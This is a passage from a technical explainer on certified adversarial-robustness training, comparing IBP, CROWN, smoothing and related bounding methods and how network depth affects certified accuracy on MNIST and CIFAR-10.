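In the two-input network from the beginning, h₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so z₂ is at most 0.75h₂ + 0.15. Substituting this into the score difference gives:

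y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15 + 0.2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.35 − 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂

Most of x₁ cancels. On the box, the right-hand side is at most −0.1, which certifies the image. IBP's bound was 0.2 and the true maximum is −0.2.

In a deep linear network, CROWN works backwards and multiplies the weight matrices together before taking any absolute values, so its bounds are exact at every depth. For the eight 45-degree rotations, CROWN gives the true radius ε, while IBP gives 16ε. In a ReLU network, only unstable neurons make CROWN's bounds loose.

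This precision takes a lot of computation. To choose the bounds for each ReLU, CROWN first needs l and u, which it finds by working back to the input from every hidden neuron. As Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, explain, the computation therefore grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP reduces this to linear growth by taking l and u from IBP and working backwards only from the output. During training, it can also mix the two final bounds:

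training bound = (1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

With β = 0.5, the bound in the example is 0.05. A common schedule lowers β from 1 to 0 as ε grows, so training ends with plain IBP.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five bounding methods in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They first measured each method's precision on a normally trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. (They call this tightness, but it describes a bounding method, whereas τ describes a network.) They then trained and certified networks with each method, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

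| Method | Precision | MNIST, 3-layer convolutional | MNIST, 5-layer fully connected | CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

hBox handles linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ has the same upper line as CROWN and a lower line parallel to it. IBP, the least precise method, produced the best network in every column. In the main comparison, its only defeat was on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP with β = 1 led by 0.7 points on the fully connected network. Jovanović and colleagues note, however, that training with a mixture of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds can often beat IBP.

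The bounds themselves can't explain this, because hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best one for IBP, but gradient descent doesn't find it. The same problem appeared in the depth experiment, where a 13-layer network could have copied a seven-layer one but training produced a worse network.

### Jumps and sensitivity

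Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. Their example is a neuron with one trainable parameter, w, whose output is ReLU(x + w) + 1 for an input x between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses 0 as the ReLU's lower bound, so the output's lower bound is 1. For w above 0, CROWN uses the line x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, so the output's lower bound is w. As w passes 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides.

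Suppose training starts at w = 0.3 and minimises this bound. Gradient descent reduces w, which lowers the bound until a step takes w below zero. The bound then jumps to 1 and stays constant, so the gradient is zero and cannot bring w back. In a large network, such a jump can occur at any unstable neuron whose interval becomes centred on zero. hBox bounds also jump, where a neuron changes from unstable to stable, but IBP and DeepZ bounds do not.

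The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and express the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. With IBP and hBox the degree stays at 1, however deep the network. With DeepZ and CROWN, for k weight layers of width M, it can reach:

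2 × 3^(k−2) × M^(k−1)

At width 100, the worst-case degree is 60,000 for three layers and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for seven. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Actual loss surfaces may be much simpler, but depth could still make training with precise bounds harder, which is the opposite of what such bounds are supposed to achieve.

The comparison of methods doesn't isolate either property, because each method differs from IBP in several ways. A more controlled experiment loosened IBP on the three-layer MNIST network. One version widened every interval before ReLU by 1.5 on each side and certified 77.3% of the images. Other versions always widened the intervals by less, which kept them tighter, but the amount jumped as the bounds changed. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 79.6%, but with 300 times as many it fell to 71.9%, so frequent jumps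 can outweigh the benefit of tighter intervals.

Removing the jumps from existing methods didn't solve the problem either. Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds in many ways, but improving one property often worsened another, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

### The loss landscape during the warm-up

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, explains the problem through the gradual increase in ε during training. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a final radius of 8/255, the loss started at 0.85 with CAP (which has the same bounds as DeepZ), 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 1.64 with IBP, but IBP did best by the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that the more precise methods settle on weights suited to a small ε and can't leave them as ε grows, because their loss surface is too rough.

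They measured roughness by the variation in loss along each gradient step and by the change in the gradient from one step to the next. Both were lower for IBP. Their theory starts from the form of a linear upper bound:

g · x + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of g) + b

In the two-input example, g is (−0.25, −1.75) and b is 0.35. Both depend on the weights, and the loss gradient can change abruptly when g does. IBP removes this source of abrupt change by setting g = 0 and putting everything into b. But the theorem assumes that b and the class probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. As Jovanović and colleagues point out, CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox violate this assumption because their bounds jump, so the evidence for those methods comes only from the measurements.

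Lee and colleagues also designed a smoother method. It keeps IBP's intervals for the hidden neurons and uses one gradient step to choose the slopes of the lower lines in the final bound. The step tightens the bound and tends to set these slopes to zero, which makes g change less. They trained a shallow and a deep network on CIFAR-10 and certified each with its own training bounds. The table shows certified accuracy, converted from their error rates.

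| Radius | Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Shallow | 44.61% | 49.85% | 50.58% |
| 2/255 | Deep | 44.52% | 53.78% | 52.11% |
| 8/255 | Shallow | 29.05% | 24.63% | 30.30% |
| 8/255 | Deep | 29.14% | 26.66% | 31.56% |

The deep network did no better than the shallow one with IBP. It beat the shallow one by 3.9 points at 2/255 and 2.0 at 8/255 with CROWN-IBP, and by 1.5 and 1.3 with the new method. This is the most direct support for the idea that tighter bounds make depth useful, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the deep one may have gained from other differences in size. None of the deep networks reached the certified accuracies of 55.99% and 35.28% that *CTBENCH* later obtained on CNN7 with well-tuned IBP.

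The results also depend on the radius. Lee and colleagues compare keeping β at 1 with lowering it to 0. At 2/255, keeping β at 1 certified 53.78% and lowering it certified 47.74%. At 8/255, keeping it at 1 certified only 26.66%, compared with a published 33.06% for lowering it. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the start and end values of β in their search and named no nine-layer network on the CROWN-IBP front.

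### Gaussian loss smoothing

Balauca and colleagues keep CROWN's bounds and smooth the loss instead. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by normal noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable if the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and that averaging makes local minima shallower.

In the one-weight example, noise with σ = 0.1 turns the jump at w = 0 into a steep slope. The smoothed bound is about 0.85 at w = −0.1 and 0.54 at w = 0, with a minimum of about 0.22 near w = 0.17. A step that goes slightly past zero now lands on a slope that leads back. The noise must be large enough to smooth the jump without flattening the whole curve.

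Averaging over all possible noise is impossible, so Balauca and colleagues tested two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) perturbs the weights in opposite directions and compares the losses. It computes no gradient, so it works even for bounds that have no usable one, but with 256 perturbed copies it explores only 128 directions at a time. Some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the gradients at two perturbed points, which takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training with CROWN.

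Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't always smooth out a jump. In the example, the gradient is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so the averaged gradient never points back across the jump. RGS's success in larger networks therefore doesn't show that jumps were the main obstacle.

The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CNN5-L is a wider CNN5, and both are much smaller than the CNN5 in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison. The CNN7 figures come from *CTBENCH*. (Balauca and colleagues list its 64.41% for MTL-IBP as accuracy under attack.)

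| Network | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | 6,800 | 37.69% | not given | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | not given | 56.36% | not given | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 64.41% | infeasible | infeasible |

Smoothing gave the best result on every network where it could be used. Trained this way, CNN5-L beat the IBP-trained CNN7 by 3.4 points with one-fourteenth of the parameters, but it was 5.1 points behind CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP. Smoothing therefore improves small networks, but no network trained with it has yet beaten the best CNN7.

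The lead of CROWN with RGS over IBP grew from 3.5 points on CNN3 to 9.6 on CNN5, and Balauca and colleagues write that the advantages of smoothing increase with depth. But most of the lead on CNN5 came from CROWN itself, which beat IBP by 7.8 points without smoothing, and the gain from adding RGS fell from 4.4 points on CNN3 to 1.8 on CNN5. CNN5 also has about 40 times as many parameters as CNN3, so depth isn't the only difference. Widening CNN5 without adding layers raised the lead over MTL-IBP from 1.1 to 3.0 points, although on MNIST the same change reduced it.

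No network in these experiments had more than five layers. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN and RGS took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or roughly 350 GPU-hours for the usual 160 epochs. On the same type of GPU, a complete IBP run took one hour and a complete MTL-IBP run took just over three. Balauca and colleagues call training CNN7 this way infeasible, and a deeper network of similar width would need even more computation.

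At 8/255, tighter bounds lost their advantage. On CNN5, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25% of images, compared with 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised CROWN's result to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that keeping a network easy to verify at large radii requires stronger restrictions on the weights than CROWN imposes. If so, a precise training bound can be a disadvantage even when optimization works well.

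### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Krukowski and colleagues borrow two other ways to track dependencies from methods for solving differential equations. One of them, affine arithmetic, uses shared terms t₁, t₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1, as hybrid zonotopes do, so linear layers don't loosen the bounds. For an unstable ReLU, it approximates the function with a line and adds a new term to cover the largest error.

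In the two-input network, x₁ is 0.6 + 0.2t₁ and x₂ is 0.4 + 0.2t₂. Krukowski and colleagues' rule for ReLU gives:

z₂ = 0.244 + 0.1125t₁ − 0.1125t₂ + 0.131t₃

The term t₃ covers the ReLU's error. Subtracting z₁ = 1 + 0.2t₁ + 0.2t₂ and adding 0.2 gives an upper bound of −0.025 on the score difference. This certifies the image, though CROWN's bound of −0.1 is tighter. Each unstable neuron adds another term, so the computation depends on the input as well as the network.

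Doubleton arithmetic keeps a fixed number of terms in two groups, one for the linear effect of the input and one for the errors from ReLUs. After each ReLU layer, it encloses the accumulated errors in a box rotated to fit their shape, which wastes less space than an upright box. Linear layers again cause no loss. But the computation grows with the cube of the largest hidden layer's size, because the method multiplies full matrices.

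Krukowski and colleagues tested the bounds near the decision boundary, using a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and medium and large ones on MNIST. On the medium and large networks, affine arithmetic came close to the range they found by sampling 1,000 points per box, and its advantage over IBP was greatest on networks trained without IBP. Doubleton arithmetic gave nearly the same bounds where they could run it, but it was too slow for the large network and, they report, even for the small network on CIFAR-10.

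They only used these methods to bound networks that had already been trained, either ordinarily or with IBP. The results therefore show that larger networks needn't have loose bounds, but not that training with better bounds would produce a more accurate deep network. Affine arithmetic's ReLU rule has no jumps when a neuron becomes stable, but its slopes depend on earlier bounds, as DeepZ's do, so training with it could run into the same sensitivity problem.

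### Smaller boxes and smaller weights

SABR and MTL-IBP keep the loose but well-behaved interval bounds but reduce their influence. With λ = 0.1, SABR starts with a box one tenth the usual radius, which makes little difference to a deep network at the start of training. In De Palma and colleagues' untrained networks, each layer added between CNN5 and CNN7 multiplied the interval loss by about 8.8, so a box ten times smaller offsets only about one extra layer.

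The effect on the trained weights could be larger, because a smaller box requires less agreement in sign between paths. If all hidden layers contribute equally, each layer of a 13-layer network needs a factor of 0.98 to reach a tightness τ of 0.8. A factor of 0.87 is enough for a τ of 0.18, which is about what SABR produced in the four-layer network at 2/255. Each layer can then have many more opposing paths, so added depth should restrict the weights less.

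In MTL-IBP, a smaller α reduces the pressure to tighten the bounds, and a deeper network can use a smaller α. De Palma and colleagues found that the best weight for their related Exp-IBP loss fell as networks became deeper. This shows that deeper networks need a weaker interval term, but not that they then outperform shallower ones.

There is little direct evidence that weaker interval losses make depth more useful. If they did, MTL-IBP should gain more than IBP when CNN7 replaces Balauca and colleagues' CNN5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both gained 10.6 points. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained more, as expected, with 9.7 points against 5.9 for IBP. But CNN7 has about 15 times as many parameters as CNN5 on Tiny ImageNet, and 61 times as many on CIFAR-10, so these gains can't be attributed to depth.

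Kaulen and colleagues' results for CNN9 and De Palma and colleagues' results for PreActResNet18, both deeper than seven layers, don't support the prediction. The large gains from these losses on CNN7 are well established, but they don't show that depth has become useful.

### The verifier's limit on depth

A weaker interval loss leaves more work to the verifier. A complete verifier can split each unstable ReLU into an active and an inactive case, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Deeper networks tend to have more neurons and looser hidden bounds, both of which can increase k. If the verifier computes CROWN bounds from scratch in each case, doubling the depth also requires about four times as much computation per case. A deeper network could therefore be more robust but have fewer images certified within the time limit.

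The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is an upper limit on this loss, because it also includes images on which a stronger attack would have succeeded. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the difference was 1.4 points on CNN5, 2.7 on CNN5-L and 3.3 on CNN7. For IBP, it was zero on CNN5 and 0.1 on CNN7. So with MTL-IBP's weaker interval loss, larger networks left more images neither certified nor successfully attacked. This happened even without added depth, since CNN5 and CNN5-L have the same number of layers.

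Incomplete verification can handle much deeper networks, and Jovanović and colleagues cite work that certifies a ResNet-34 with linear relaxations. But the weaker the interval loss, the more a network depends on complete verification, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as often infeasible for difficult cases within a reasonable budget. The two extra layers in CNN9 didn't make verification prohibitively slow, since verifying CNN9 took less time on average than verifying wide CNN7.

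Accuracy under attack can help show whether verification or training is the limit. If a deeper network has higher accuracy under attack than CNN7 but lower certified accuracy, verification is the likely obstacle. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments at 24/255, PreActResNet18 had slightly lower accuracy under attack than CNN7 after Exp-IBP training. Even with ten-step adversarial training and no interval bounds, the two networks were almost equal on this measure. At that radius and with that training recipe, depth gave no advantage that a verifier could have failed to certify.
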